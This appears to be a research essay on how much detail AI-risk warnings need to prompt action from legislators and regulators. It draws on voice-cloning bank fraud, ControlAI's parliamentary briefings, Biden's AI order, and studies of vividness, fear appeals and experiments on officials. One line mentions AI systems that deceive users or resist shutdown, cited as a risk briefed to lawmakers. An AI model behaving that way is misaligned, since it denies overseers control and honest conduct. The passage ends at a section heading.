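# How Much Detail Legislators and Regulators Need to Act on AI Warnings

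## What officials are told, and what counts as acting on it

Researchers, company staff, executives and campaigners warn governments about artificial intelligence (AI) in open letters, testimony, private briefings, test results and live demonstrations. The dangers they describe range from telephone fraud to human extinction. An official who hears only that AI is dangerous may not believe it, or may believe it but not know what to do. Explaining exactly how an attack works may be more convincing, but if the explanation leaks or enters a public record, it can help somebody carry out the attack. People who give these warnings therefore need to know how little detail is enough to get a government to act.

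The word "detail" runs together three things. Specificity is how much a warning tells about who would do what, to whom, when and by what means. Vividness is how concrete, emotional and easy to picture a message is, as distinct from how much it proves. Numerical precision is how exact its figures are. They come apart easily. When President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, he told the audience about watching a fake of himself and asking "When the hell did I say that?", according to The Independent's *Why Biden is so concerned about AI*. That is vivid, but it specifies no crime and no victim. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", as Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. The sentence is frightening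 and even has a rough deadline, yet it names no route and no actor. (An intelligence analyst would call it strategic warning, notice that a type of threat is growing, as opposed to tactical warning of a particular threat.)

### Five levels of warning

Warnings fall into five levels of specificity. A general risk statement names a danger and its scale, but not how, when or through whom it would come about. A mechanism description identifies who could do what and broadly how, without giving the steps. Evidence of capability is a test result, or a live or recorded demonstration of an AI system doing all or part of what the warning describes. A real incident is a case that has already happened. Operational detail is information specific enough to help someone cause the harm.

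Voice-cloning fraud against bank customers is a harmless example because banks, senators and newspapers have discussed it openly since 2023. A criminal uses software to copy a person's voice from a recording, then uses the copy to deceive a customer or a bank. Vice's *Senator Asks Big Banks How They're Going to Stop AI Cloned Voices* describes a reporter's attempt to use a clone on a real bank. Four senators later wrote about the fraud to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer finance, in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2023). American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* covers the remarks that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made on the subject at a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025. The FBI's figures for 2025 come from KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) and from AARP,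 the American association for older people.

| Level | What the warning tells an official | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| General risk statement | AI impersonation will bring a fraud crisis in financial services | Altman's speech, in American Banker |
| Mechanism description | Fraudsters can imitate a relative, a financial adviser or a bank employee, and customers who trust the voice are more likely to fall for the scam | Letter to the CFPB, Senate Banking Committee |
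| Evidence of capability | A reporter's cloned voice got past a British bank's voice check | Journalists' test, Vice |
| Real incident | In 2025 Americans filed 22,364 complaints about AI-related scams and reported losses of $893 million; cloned "family in distress" calls were among the scams | FBI figures, in KTVU and AARP |

Real warnings are less tidy than the table. Altman also made a claim about capability in his speech, that AI had "fully defeated" the voiceprint as a security check, which PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Says AI Has 'Defeated' Bank Voice ID Protections* quotes. He did not demonstrate this. The FBI total is precise and proves that people lost money, but adding up thousands of incidents leaves out the victim, date and method of each one. The total also combines cloned voices with fake profiles and forged documents, and it gives less detail about method than the senators' letter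 does.

Operational detail would add which product to use, what recording to obtain, which bank has the weakest check and what to say to get through it. A bank's own fraud team might need some of that to fix the weakness, but a senator would probably have no use for it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that information can help an attacker even without detailed instructions. In *Information Hazards*, a catalogue of the ways true information can cause harm, Bostrom (2011) distinguishes data hazards, such as a blueprint or genetic sequence, from idea hazards, where a well-prepared person needs only the general idea. Merely demonstrating that something is possible can encourage others to try it. Public worry can also create an attention hazard by narrowing an adversary's search among countless options, even if every fact was already in print. Bostrom adds that clumsy suppression often backfires,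 because people infer that the hidden information is valuable. The catalogue does not weigh these harms against the benefits of informing people, so it gives no cut-off for how much detail a warning should include. But describing a mechanism or giving a demonstration can itself cause harm, which is a reason to ask whether the extra detail is useful.

### A scale for the response

What it buys depends on what counts as a response. On September 11, 2026 Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* (2026) described dozens of lawmakers of both parties with new proposals. Four days later came Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Both were accurate, about different kinds of action. Six kinds are worth keeping apart:

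- Attention. An official asks questions, writes letters or holds a hearing. After the test on the British bank, Sherrod Brown, then chair of the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to the heads of six large financial firms to ask how they secured their voice checks.
- Public position. An official signs a statement or calls for action by name. In November 2026 leading Democrats demanded restrictions after press reports of alarm inside AI companies, as Mills (2026) recounts in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*.
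- Proposed bill. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Democrat and a Republican, have one that would require developers to build a human-operated "kill switch" into AI systems.
- Voluntary measure. Companies change their practice or promise to, and nobody can compel them. Banks that rely less on voice checks belong here, and so do the safety commitments that the White House obtained from AI companies in 2023.
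- Binding measure. This is a law, rule or order that officials can enforce against those it covers. Biden's 2023 order required leading developers to share safety test results with the government.
- A measure still in force two years later. Biden's order fails this test: President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 passes. A petition for its repeal drew more than half a million signatures, Parliament debated repeal and rejected it, and the government has since tightened the Act, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum.

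The middle of the order is approximate, because a voluntary change at six banks may protect more customers than a bill that never gets a vote. The two-year period is also arbitrary, but it is long enough for an election or a lobbying campaign to undo something officials did in a hurry.

### Who acts, and under what limits

Most legislators acting alone can do little more than question, publicise and propose. When Coxon's warning spread, the House of Representatives had four working days left before the November election, and Solender found no sign that its Republican leaders considered the matter urgent. Some members wanted a special committee on AI, but others privately objected that it would intrude on the territory of existing committees. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) also reports that the House Speaker preferred a "partnership" with AI companies,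 and that the companies disagreed about negotiations under way in the Senate. These obstacles had little to do with how detailed the warning was.

Staff decide much of what a legislator reads. ControlAI, a group that campaigns to prevent the development of AI far more capable than people (superintelligence), has briefed legislators and staff in both Britain and the United States. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports 140 first briefings in the United Kingdom up to February 2026, 126 of them directly to parliamentarians. In the United States, the group met more staff than legislators. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports meetings with 18 members of Congress and the staff of more than 90 offices over about nine months. A British parliamentarian's team is often two to five people who cover every subject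 from bus services to defence, and García Martínez doubts that they have time to find and decode technical papers. One parliamentarian interrupted an explanation to ask, "what can I do about it?" Answering that question requires what researchers call efficacy information, the part of a warning that explains what can be done and why it would work, rather than more facts about the danger.

Regulators have expertise and enforcement powers, but only the powers that earlier laws gave them. The four senators who wrote to the CFPB asked it to review the risk and act under its "existing authorities". FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crimes bureau, stayed within the same limits when it sent banks an alert in November 2024. It listed warning signs of deepfake fraud (fraud with AI-made imitations of real people) and reminded banks of reporting duties they already had. FinCEN had noticed the trend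 in the banks' own reports of suspicious activity. A regulator that wants to write a new rule needs a written record of evidence that can withstand a legal challenge.

Presidents, ministers and their advisers can move fastest. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) reports that the tasks in Biden's order had deadlines of 90 days to a year, with the safety and security tasks due first. The order relied on an existing statute, the Defense Production Act, and a successor could cancel it with a signature. These officials are also the hardest for an outsider to reach. By lgonza's count, British ministers held at least 530 documented AI-related meetings with industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

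### Two rival answers

Some campaigners think a general statement is enough if the right people make it and others keep repeating it. Their best example is ControlAI's campaign in Britain. ControlAI asks parliamentarians to support a short text that opens by reporting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads regard the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, and that calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. The text describes no mechanism. Staffers and MPs who saw the draft predicted that nobody would sign anything that mentioned "extinction", but more than 100 parliamentarians had signed by February 2026, and 125 by May. García Martínez says the first ten came slowly, but after 40 or 50, supporters began to introduce colleagues and each new name took less effort. On this view, officials respond to who is worried and how many of their peers have already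 said they are, and technical detail mostly doesn't matter.

The evidence has weaknesses. Both accounts come from people close to the campaign (lgonza declares the conflict of interest), and the campaign mainly won public positions. It also led to two debates in the House of Lords and to an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, which the Commons had not yet considered when lgonza wrote. Another weakness is that most signatories had first attended a briefing that was more specific than the general text they signed. In those meetings García Martínez explained, for instance, that no engineer programs an AI system to deceive its users or resist shutdown.

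The opposing view is that officials act only on concrete cases, and much of the support for it comes from officials. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models, and wrote that the approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Representative Zoe Lofgren and colleagues had urged a veto because they saw little scientific evidence of the mass-casualty harms that motivated the bill. In September 2026 a senior Democrat on a House committee told Solender that people who arrive with extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a March 2026 trial in which the Social Change Lab measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about different AI harms. Environmental harms scored 100 on its index and human extinction scored 14. The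 participants were members of the public, though, and the essay accepts that the extinction message worked on parliamentarians.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), which contains the quotations from Newsom and Lofgren, argues that officials should not wait for the cases they ask for. Harms that are hard to measure or have no precedent leave little evidence until late. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine times without disaster before it was destroyed on its tenth launch. Companies also hold much of the relevant evidence and have reasons not to publish it. The paper concludes that regulation should first uncover evidence, which a government can begin doing before anyone has been harmed.

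Each side may be right about a different level of action. A backbencher risks little by giving a signature, while a law puts duties on companies that will fight it, so the detail that is enough to get a signature may not be enough to pass a law.

### Why cause is hard to establish

To test either answer, researchers must show that a particular warning produced a particular action, which is difficult because officials seldom receive one warning at a time. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI is the standard example. In the months before it, according to Boak and O'Brien, Biden saw fake images of himself and his dog, learned that three seconds of speech are enough to clone a voice, questioned technology executives and civil society groups, and put AI on the agenda of two cabinet meetings. He also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI one weekend at Camp David, and he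 regretted how late the government had come to the harms of social media. Meanwhile, labour and civil rights groups were pressing for their own protections, and the European Union was close to finishing its AI law.

The film is probably the weakest cause on the list, though it makes the best anecdote. Fortune (2023) points out that it opened on July 12, that nobody has established when Biden saw it, that the order was months in the making, and that Biden was already alarmed. Nearly everything on the list came before the order, so timing alone can't show what influenced it.

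Failures are also hard to explain. If Congress does nothing after a vague warning, the cause may be the vagueness, the legislative calendar, a president opposed to regulation, or political spending. García Martínez cites up to $200 million that technology companies and investors were putting into political groups ahead of the 2026 elections. A more detailed warning in the same week might also have failed.

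Two kinds of evidence show that a warning influenced an official better than the order of events does. One is a document in which the official names the source. Brown's letter to the banks cited the journalists' test, which makes the link about as firm as it can be, though the test led only to questions. The other is a match between what an official saw and what the measure contains. Boak and O'Brien report that the prospect of false images and sounds led Biden to give priority to labelling AI-made content, and the order directed the Commerce Department to write guidance on such labelling. This match explains that provision, but not why Biden issued an order.

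## How vivid examples, stories and statistics change judgments of risk

Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether a concrete case persuades where an abstract statement fails, mostly with advertisements, health leaflets and charity appeals. Their experiments support a much weaker version of this idea than advertisers, health campaigners and people who brief politicians believe. Those who brief politicians look for examples like Biden's story about the fake of himself, but the evidence is better for telling people what they can do.

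### Four reasons why a vivid case might work

The best-known explanation, availability, is that people judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind. A picture of a crashed aircraft is easier to remember than an accident rate, so it should have more influence when someone later judges how dangerous flying is. If this explanation is right, vivid messages should have the most effect on people who remember them.

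Emotion may instead explain why vivid examples affect people's judgment. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) distinguishes fast thinking based on feeling from slower thinking based on calculation. A specific, personal case triggers the fast kind, and people then judge how much the case matters by how strongly they feel about it.

The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to give more help to one specific person than to many people described by a statistic. Emotion could explain it, but so could the way people judge proportions. People react to the proportion of a group that is harmed as well as the number, so ten deaths in a community of 200 alarm them more than ten deaths among millions. A named victim is a group of one, so helping her seems to solve the whole problem.

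Writing about climate change in 2006, the psychologist Elke Weber distinguished between learning about a risk from experience and learning about it from a description. People whose houses have flooded worry about floods, but most people who have only read a flood probability don't, and people who don't worry take few precautions. Experience can also mislead, since most people have never been through a rare disaster and may underestimate the risk until one happens. No official has experienced an AI catastrophe, so a warning about one has to rely on description or on a demonstration that stands in for experience.

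### What vividness adds on average

Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory studies in 1982 and judged the vividness effect "weak if existent at all". *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) quotes that judgment and describes two later experiments in which people rated the vivid version of a message as more persuasive, although it changed their attitudes no more than the plain version did. That may be why people who write messages professionally still believe vividness persuades.

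Blondé and Girandola pooled 43 experiments with 7,575 participants. Each experiment randomly assigned people to a vivid or a plain version of a message, for instance one with a photograph instead of a scientific diagram, or a testimony instead of neutral facts. They measured the effect with Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores). *d* was 0.31 for attitudes and 0.39 for intentions to act. A *d* of 0.31 means that the average reader of the vivid version was more favourable than about 62% of the people who read the plain one, compared with 50% if vividness had no effect.

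That estimate is probably too high. Without the outlying results, it fell to 0.17 for attitudes and 0.22 for intentions. Blondé and Girandola also had to leave out experiments that reported a null result without giving the averages, and their test for unpublished failures came close to indicating a problem for attitudes (p = 0.07, with a threshold of 0.05). Results varied widely between experiments. In one by Frey and Eagly, with 171 students, the vivid message was less persuasive than the plain one (*d* = −0.46), apparently because the vivid details distracted the students from the argument.

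The subject of the message mattered too. Vivid detail improved attitudes more when the message promoted something pleasant, usually a product, than when it concerned something unpleasant, such as a disease, which should worry people whose job is to give warnings. The experiments in *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments* support one explanation, that the effect depends on how favourable a person's available information is. A member of Congress who hears a vivid account of a rogue AI and thinks of a film villain may well find the account less credible as a result.

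The evidence partly supports the availability explanation. In the eight experiments that measured both memory and attitudes, the vividness effect was larger where people recalled more of the message. But Blondé and Girandola also describe a study in which photographs improved people's memory of the arguments and changed their judgments. According to a causal analysis, the better memory had not produced the change.

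### One child against millions

In the most famous experiments on single victims, Small and colleagues paid people around a Pennsylvania university $5 for an unrelated survey, then invited them to give some of it to Save the Children. Some read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger, and saw her picture. Others read figures on food shortages and displacement in four African countries, including that more than 11 million Ethiopians needed food.

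In the first experiment, Small and colleagues taught half of the 121 participants about the identifiable victim effect beforehand. Among the other half, those who read about Rokia gave $2.83 on average and those who read the figures gave $1.17. Among those taught about the effect, the averages were $1.36 and $1.26, so knowing about the bias reduced gifts to the girl but barely changed gifts to the millions of statistical victims. In a later experiment with 159 people, participants gave an average of $2.38 when they read only Rokia's story, $1.14 when they read only the figures, and $1.43 when they read both.

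Small and colleagues also tried to change how people were thinking by having 165 participants first answer either arithmetic problems or questions about their feelings. Gifts to Rokia averaged $1.19 after the arithmetic and $2.34 after the questions about feelings, while gifts to the statistical victims barely changed. This fits the emotional explanation. In the first experiment, however, the people who read about Rokia did not report significantly stronger feelings than those who read the figures, although their feelings predicted their gifts better.

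Later evidence only weakly supports advising advocates to tell one person's story and leave out the numbers. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, records one attempt to repeat the original work, by Maier and colleagues in 2024, and lists it as failed. Whether the victim was identifiable explained 0.0% of the variation in the outcome, with an upper confidence limit of 0.3%. Across 41 pooled comparisons, the correlation between identifying victims and helping them averages 0.05, or about a quarter of one percent of the variation. The correlation rises to 0.10 for a single identified victim, while identifying a whole group may slightly reduce help.

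*New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* (Lake, 2026) describes a review by René Bekkers and colleagues at VU Amsterdam, which found that the identifiable victim effect had failed to appear in field experiments and in a registered report, a study that a journal accepts before anybody knows the results.

The number of victims may matter more than whether they have names, but this is unsettled. *Helping one or helping many?* pooled 95 samples with 13,259 people and found that larger groups of victims attracted less help. But when 1,835 Americans read about either one sick child or eight, the number of children made no difference to how much they said they would give.

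### Stories against figures

Experiments on charity appeals measure generosity, but a warning has to convince people that a danger is real. A few of the experiments that Blondé and Girandola pooled come closer to testing this, because they compared a story with statistical evidence. De Wit and colleagues, with 118 internet users, found a very large advantage for the story in what people intended to do (*d* = 2.22). Hong and Park, with 181 students, found hardly any difference in attitudes (0.12), as did Keller and Block with 190 (−0.08).

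Across all the experiments, testimony and case stories affected intentions more than other kinds of vividness did, but they had no reliable advantage in changing attitudes. Only five of the testimony experiments measured intentions, and one of these, by De Wit and colleagues, had an extreme result that may account for much of the difference. If the difference is real, stories suit listeners who already accept the danger but have not yet acted on it.

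Stories and figures also show different things. One case of voice-cloning fraud shows that the fraud can work, and a count of complaints shows roughly how common it is. An official deciding whether the problem deserves a rule can use both. The Rokia result is only a weak reason to keep figures away from a story, because an attempt to replicate it failed.

### Fear, and something to do about it

Warnings about AI are usually meant to frighten people at least a little. In 1992, *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* introduced Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, an influential account of why frightening messages sometimes fail.

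*Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) describes a model in which people appraise a threat and then their ability to deal with it. They first judge how serious the threat is and how likely it is to reach them. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, they do nothing. If it seems serious, they go on to judge whether they can carry out the recommended response (self-efficacy) and whether it would work (response efficacy). As long as efficacy seems greater than the threat, they deal with the danger, for example by wearing sunscreen against skin cancer. Once the threat seems greater than anything they can do, they deal with their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the risk or resenting the person who raised it. Witte calls this crossover the critical point. The model predicts that, beyond it, a more alarming message will do harm unless it also gives people more reason to think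 they can cope.

Radon, a natural gas that can cause lung cancer when it collects in houses, illustrates the first appraisal. In 1988 the US authorities announced that 80 million households should test for it. The test was simple and cheap, but people assumed that their own level was below average, and few did the test. The aftermath of the Chernobyl accident illustrates the second. European governments tried to reassure the public that their own reactors were safe. But in a poll near two French nuclear power stations, 11% of people wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know what measures would protect the public if one happened. Witte observes that risk messages often leave out efficacy information altogether.

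Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, tested this theory and its rivals on 248 samples from 127 articles, with 27,372 participants. On average, the frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction (*d* = 0.29). Messages with efficacy statements did better, but those without them did not backfire, contrary to a strict reading of the model. Tannenbaum and colleagues identified no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. Leaving out the efficacy information seems to weaken the message without driving most people into denial.

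Individual studies behind the averages differ widely. In an experiment by Wong and Cappella, the threat had no effect with a weak efficacy message (−0.01) and a large effect with a strong one (0.81), with over 270 people in each comparison. In a much smaller experiment by Ordoñana and colleagues, the threat had similar effects with and without efficacy information (0.52 and 0.59). Researchers measured fear itself in only 71 of the 248 samples, so the results are better evidence about the effects of frightening messages than about the effects of fear.

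Messages that stressed the reader's own risk, without stressing how severe the harm would be, changed intentions and behaviour but not attitudes. One breast cancer leaflet stated that one woman in fourteen develops the disease, then added "You also run that risk!" Fear appeals also worked better when they asked for a single act, such as getting vaccinated, than when they asked for a habit, such as exercise. Fear may therefore be better at getting people to sign a statement on AI, which is a single act, than at getting a bill through a legislature, which takes repeated effort over months.

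In a 1965 study from the collection, Powell compared threats to the listener, to the listener's family and to the nation. The threat to the family changed attitudes strongly (0.84), the threat to the nation had almost no effect (0.01), and the threat to the listener moved attitudes away from the message (−0.52). Each comparison had fewer than 30 men, so this is very weak evidence, but a replication might be useful to people who warn about national or global dangers.

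Some reviewers are far more sceptical about fear appeals. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* cites reviews which concluded that threatening messages change behaviour only in rare conditions, when people feel both at risk and able to respond, and that messages which build confidence in the response protect people better. The two camps disagree much less about telling people how they can face a threat. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a general consensus, backed by three meta-analyses, that this is beneficial. Similarly, Lake reports in the Amsterdam review of charitable giving that donors give more when their gift is more likely to push a campaign over its target.

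A backbencher may believe that an emergency power to shut down data centres would work, but see no way for one member to obtain it. The parliamentarian who interrupted a ControlAI briefing was asking about this second part of efficacy, called self-efficacy. A useful answer would be an amendment to support, a minister to write to or a committee that is taking evidence.

Research on public warnings for floods, storms and other hazards gives similar advice. It recommends that a warning include its source, the hazard, the location, the time and guidance on what to do. ControlAI's short text includes the source, the hazard and the guidance, but no location or time. A family in the path of a flood needs both immediately to decide whether and when to leave. A missing detail matters less to a legislator, who can ask for it, provided that somebody is there to answer.

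### When the example points the wrong way

A message can make people more ready to act without improving their judgment of the risk. *When information security depends on font size* describes a computer security experiment with nearly 1,500 participants. People who saw a prominent, threatening warning felt more fear and had stronger intentions to act than those who saw a faint, mild one, but they did not think themselves significantly more vulnerable.

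Which cause people are ready to help then depends on the example. In 1987 the American public sent more than $700,000 after a child known as Baby Jessica fell into a well in Texas. People later contributed over $48,000 to save a dog from a ship adrift in the Pacific. Small and colleagues contrast the money for Jessica with the weak reaction to the thousands of children who die in car accidents in a year. In defence of such giving, they add that many of the donors might have given nothing to anyone without an identifiable victim.

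Even a passing phrase can redirect attention. Henkel, Oslislo and Schwerter (2026), in *Cues, Attention, and Charitable Giving*, found in online experiments that drawing attention to local needs reduced gifts to an international cause, while drawing attention to global needs increased them. They then studied an appeal to 105,000 donors that mentioned fellow donors to raise more money. The mention instead cut giving by 33%, plausibly because it made people think of needs close to home.

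A vivid AI example tends to steer people toward a remedy for that particular case. An official who has just heard a cloned voice get past a bank's security checks will probably ask for better voice checks, which will not stop a scam that relies on a fake profile or a forged document. Whoever chooses the example should therefore say how typical it is and which other cases the proposed remedy would miss.

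### Students and small sums

Nearly all the people in these experiments were students or other members of the public. In about 81% of the samples that Blondé and Girandola pooled, the participants were students. The people who read about Rokia were deciding what to do with five dollars. Much of the fear research concerns participants' own health, where the person who hears the warning is also the one who can act on it and benefit.

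Legislators decide on behalf of other people, with advice from staff, party leaders and lobbyists, and they repeatedly hear about the same danger from people who disagree. They are also older than the average student, and Blondé and Girandola found that vividness had larger effects on intentions among older participants, though only six experiments allowed that comparison. The Social Change Lab's trial of AI messages leaves the same uncertainty about legislators. Its messages also differed in subject, so it is unclear how much of the gap between environmental harms and extinction came from concreteness.

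## Experiments on legislators and officials

Several research teams have experimented on officials instead of students, and one of these teams wrote to officials about AI. The teams' measures of success ranged from opening a link to changing how a town collects its taxes.

### Emails about AI to 7,300 offices

In late 2021 the political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Schiff, working with a non-partisan AI think tank, emailed about 7,300 state legislative offices in the United States. They randomly sent each office one of six emails. The two control emails gave only background on the think tank and a link to its website. Two others offered neutral facts about AI with a fact sheet, as expert information, and the last two told a story. Within each pair, one email stressed economic and technological competition and the other stressed ethics. The competition story was about growing competition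 between the United States and China, and the ethics story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. The emails also invited legislators to a webinar that December.

In *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) measured whether anyone in the office clicked through to further material, registered for the webinar or attended it. They found that expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control emails and stories by 34%, and they treat the two as equally effective. Emails about ethics did as well as emails about competition, regardless of party. Engagement was higher among offices in legislatures with more staff and resources, and among offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI.

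A click shows that someone was curious enough to open a page, but that person may have been an assistant, read only two lines, or come away unconvinced. The percentages are also relative to the control group. If 50 of every 1,000 control offices had engaged, a 34% increase would mean 17 more per 1,000.

The Schiffs also did not vary how specific a warning was. Their stories included both the arrest of Robert Williams, a real incident with a named victim, and competition with China, which is closer to a general risk statement. The result is most useful to someone writing a first email, who can apparently do better by opening with a story or a fact sheet than by describing their own organisation.

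### A quarter of an hour with a legislator

Adam Zelizer measured something closer to a decision in a 2015 experiment in a southern state legislature, which he does not name. He was a doctoral student working as an unpaid intern for the veterans' caucus, an informal group of members. He prepared research reports on 16 bills about veterans and met individually with 76 members of the 99-seat lower house, briefing each for about 15 minutes on four of the bills, chosen at random. His reports ran to about a page and covered the current law, the problem, the proposed change and the cost. He told members that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills, and he left out the views of other politicians and interest groups.

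*Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018) found that legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills that Zelizer had explained to them and 8.1% of the bills that he had not. That is roughly one extra cosponsorship for every 20 times he explained a bill to a legislator. Cosponsors publicly attach their names to a bill, which is a much stronger signal than a click.

Information could also reduce support for a bill. One of the 16 bills had a serious drafting error, and Zelizer's briefings criticised the bill. The sponsor corrected the error before the vote, but only about 76% of the members who had heard the criticism voted for the bill, compared with 93% of the others. Zelizer singled out this one bill after the fact, and he warns against generalising from it.

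The briefings worked mainly on legislators who already leaned towards a bill. Zelizer estimated each member's leaning from how often they had cosponsored other bills by the same sponsor. Among members who had done so at an average rate, the briefing raised cosponsorship from 5.1% to 10.7%. It made little difference among those who rarely supported the sponsor. Zelizer's article on the same experiment, *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018), concludes that better information can increase polarisation, because it persuades likely supporters but does not move likely opponents. A briefing on AI may therefore give a sympathetic member the confidence to cosponsor a bill but do nothing to persuade a sceptic.

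Veterans' bills were also an easy subject. None of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans, and the legislature had abolished its committee on veterans' affairs, so members had few other places to learn about the bills and heard little opposition to them. Even so, only six of the 16 reached the floor. One bill would have let students in military training keep a state scholarship for longer. It was popular in principle but probably died because it would have cost the state more than $200,000 a year.

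Zelizer returned in 2016 to find out whether a briefing travels. Legislators in that state shared offices, and their assistants sat together in a common room where, he noticed, most of the talking happened. Members whose office-mate had received a briefing became more likely to cosponsor the bill themselves. In an interview with Grossmann (2022), in *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, Zelizer put this indirect effect at about 60% of the direct one. (His dissertation had put it at nearly 80%.)

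In the same programme, Christian Fong said that when a member of Congress joins a committee mid-session, colleagues who usually cosponsor that member's bills vote with them about four more times over the session on the committee's subjects. The committee seats were not randomly assigned, but the pattern fits Zelizer's. It also makes ControlAI's account of its British campaign more believable, since the group says that later signatures came partly through colleagues. Briefing one legislator well may therefore have more effect than a count of meetings suggests.

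### What a sentence from experts can do

In *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, Nathan Lee (2021) tested much less information on more divisive subjects. Lee surveyed 690 state and local policymakers in the United States about needle exchanges for drug users, genetically modified food and rent control. Some of them, chosen at random, read one extra sentence on a subject, which said that experts at several universities had examined the issue and concluded that needle exchanges do not increase drug use, that genetically modified food is safe to eat, or that rent control does not increase the overall availability of affordable housing. The sentence contained no figures, named study or explanation, so its form is closer to a public statement by AI scientists than to a technical briefing.

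Lee then asked what share of the relevant experts held that view, and whether the respondent supported the policy. On a scale from 0 to 1, estimates of expert agreement rose by between 0.08 and 0.14, though this question partly tests whether people had noticed the sentence. Views on the policy moved less, by 0.08 on genetically modified food, 0.09 on rent control, and 0.04 on needle exchanges, the last small enough to be chance. Democrats and Republicans were 0.29 apart on both needle exchanges and rent control, so even the largest shift in policy views was less than a third of the gap between the parties.

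Democrats and Republicans moved by similar amounts, even when the experts' conclusion was awkward for their side. But Lee points out that the party that already agreed with the experts had less room to move, which could hide some partisan resistance. When he recoded the answers as agreeing or disagreeing with the experts, Republicans moved more than Democrats on rent control, where the finding suited them. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, reran Lee's analysis without surveying new officials and obtained nearly the same results.

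Knowing more does not by itself reduce partisan disagreement among politicians. In *More Accurate, But No Less Polarized*, Lee, Nyhan and colleagues (2021) asked officials and members of the public the same factual questions. The officials answered more accurately, but Democratic and Republican officials were as far apart on the facts as their voters were.

In Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?*, Daniel Bergan and three colleagues describe a more recent experiment that compared strong evidence with weak. They showed 232 elected local officials evidence on policies such as cash assistance and stand-your-ground laws. The strong evidence came from several studies with large samples, while the weak evidence came from one small study or an anecdote, such as a local news story about a cash programme in Birmingham, Alabama. Strong evidence raised support by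 about one point on a seven-point scale, and weak evidence barely changed it. Lee's single sentence moved opinion by roughly a quarter to half a point on a scale of the same length. The two experiments involved different officials and policies, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that evidence from studies persuades officials more than a bare report of what experts think.

Bergan's result seems to contradict the Schiffs' finding that stories do as well as expert information. The results differ partly because the Schiffs measured interest and Bergan measured support. The anecdotes also supported different kinds of claims. One wrongful arrest, like one case of voice-cloning fraud, is enough to show that a harm can happen, but a news story about one town is poor evidence that cash assistance works in general. Arguing that a proposed AI law would work also takes more than one anecdote.

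### From opinion to adoption

Few experiments test whether evidence changes what a government does. The best known is *How Research Affects Policy*, by Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira, Gautam Rao and Juan Santini (2021), who worked with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, valued studies with larger samples more, and changed their beliefs when they saw the findings. In a second experiment, some mayors learned about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Their municipalities became 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. The letters are cheap and bring in money, and a mayor can order them without asking a legislature.

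Other work suggests that officials are less careful with numbers. Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville, in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, found that officials responded more to good news about a programme than to bad news, and gave too little weight to the uncertainty around an estimate. Mattie Toma and Elizabeth Bell found that US federal officials' judgment of a programme's worth rose only weakly with the size of its effect. Showing them two programmes side by side made them more sensitive to the difference. Officials may likewise find a figure for AI-related losses more meaningful when they see it next to a loss they already know.

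| Experiment | What officials received | Furthest outcome measured | How contested the subject was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff and Schiff | An email | Attending a webinar | New, with few settled party positions |
| Lee | One sentence | Opinion in a survey | Parties far apart on two of three issues |
| Bergan and colleagues, in Good Authority | Strong or weak evidence | Opinion in a survey | Ideological, but in a local setting |
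| Zelizer | A personal briefing and short reports | Cosponsorship, and votes on one bill | Popular, with little opposition |
| Hjort and colleagues | Research on a cheap policy | A change in what the municipality did | Mostly administrative |

The teams that recorded public action worked on the least controversial subjects, and none tried to get a binding measure passed while companies lobbied against it. Their results are therefore better evidence about how to win a supporter, or a practical change within an official's own powers, than about how to pass an AI law.

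### Do staff and members want different things?

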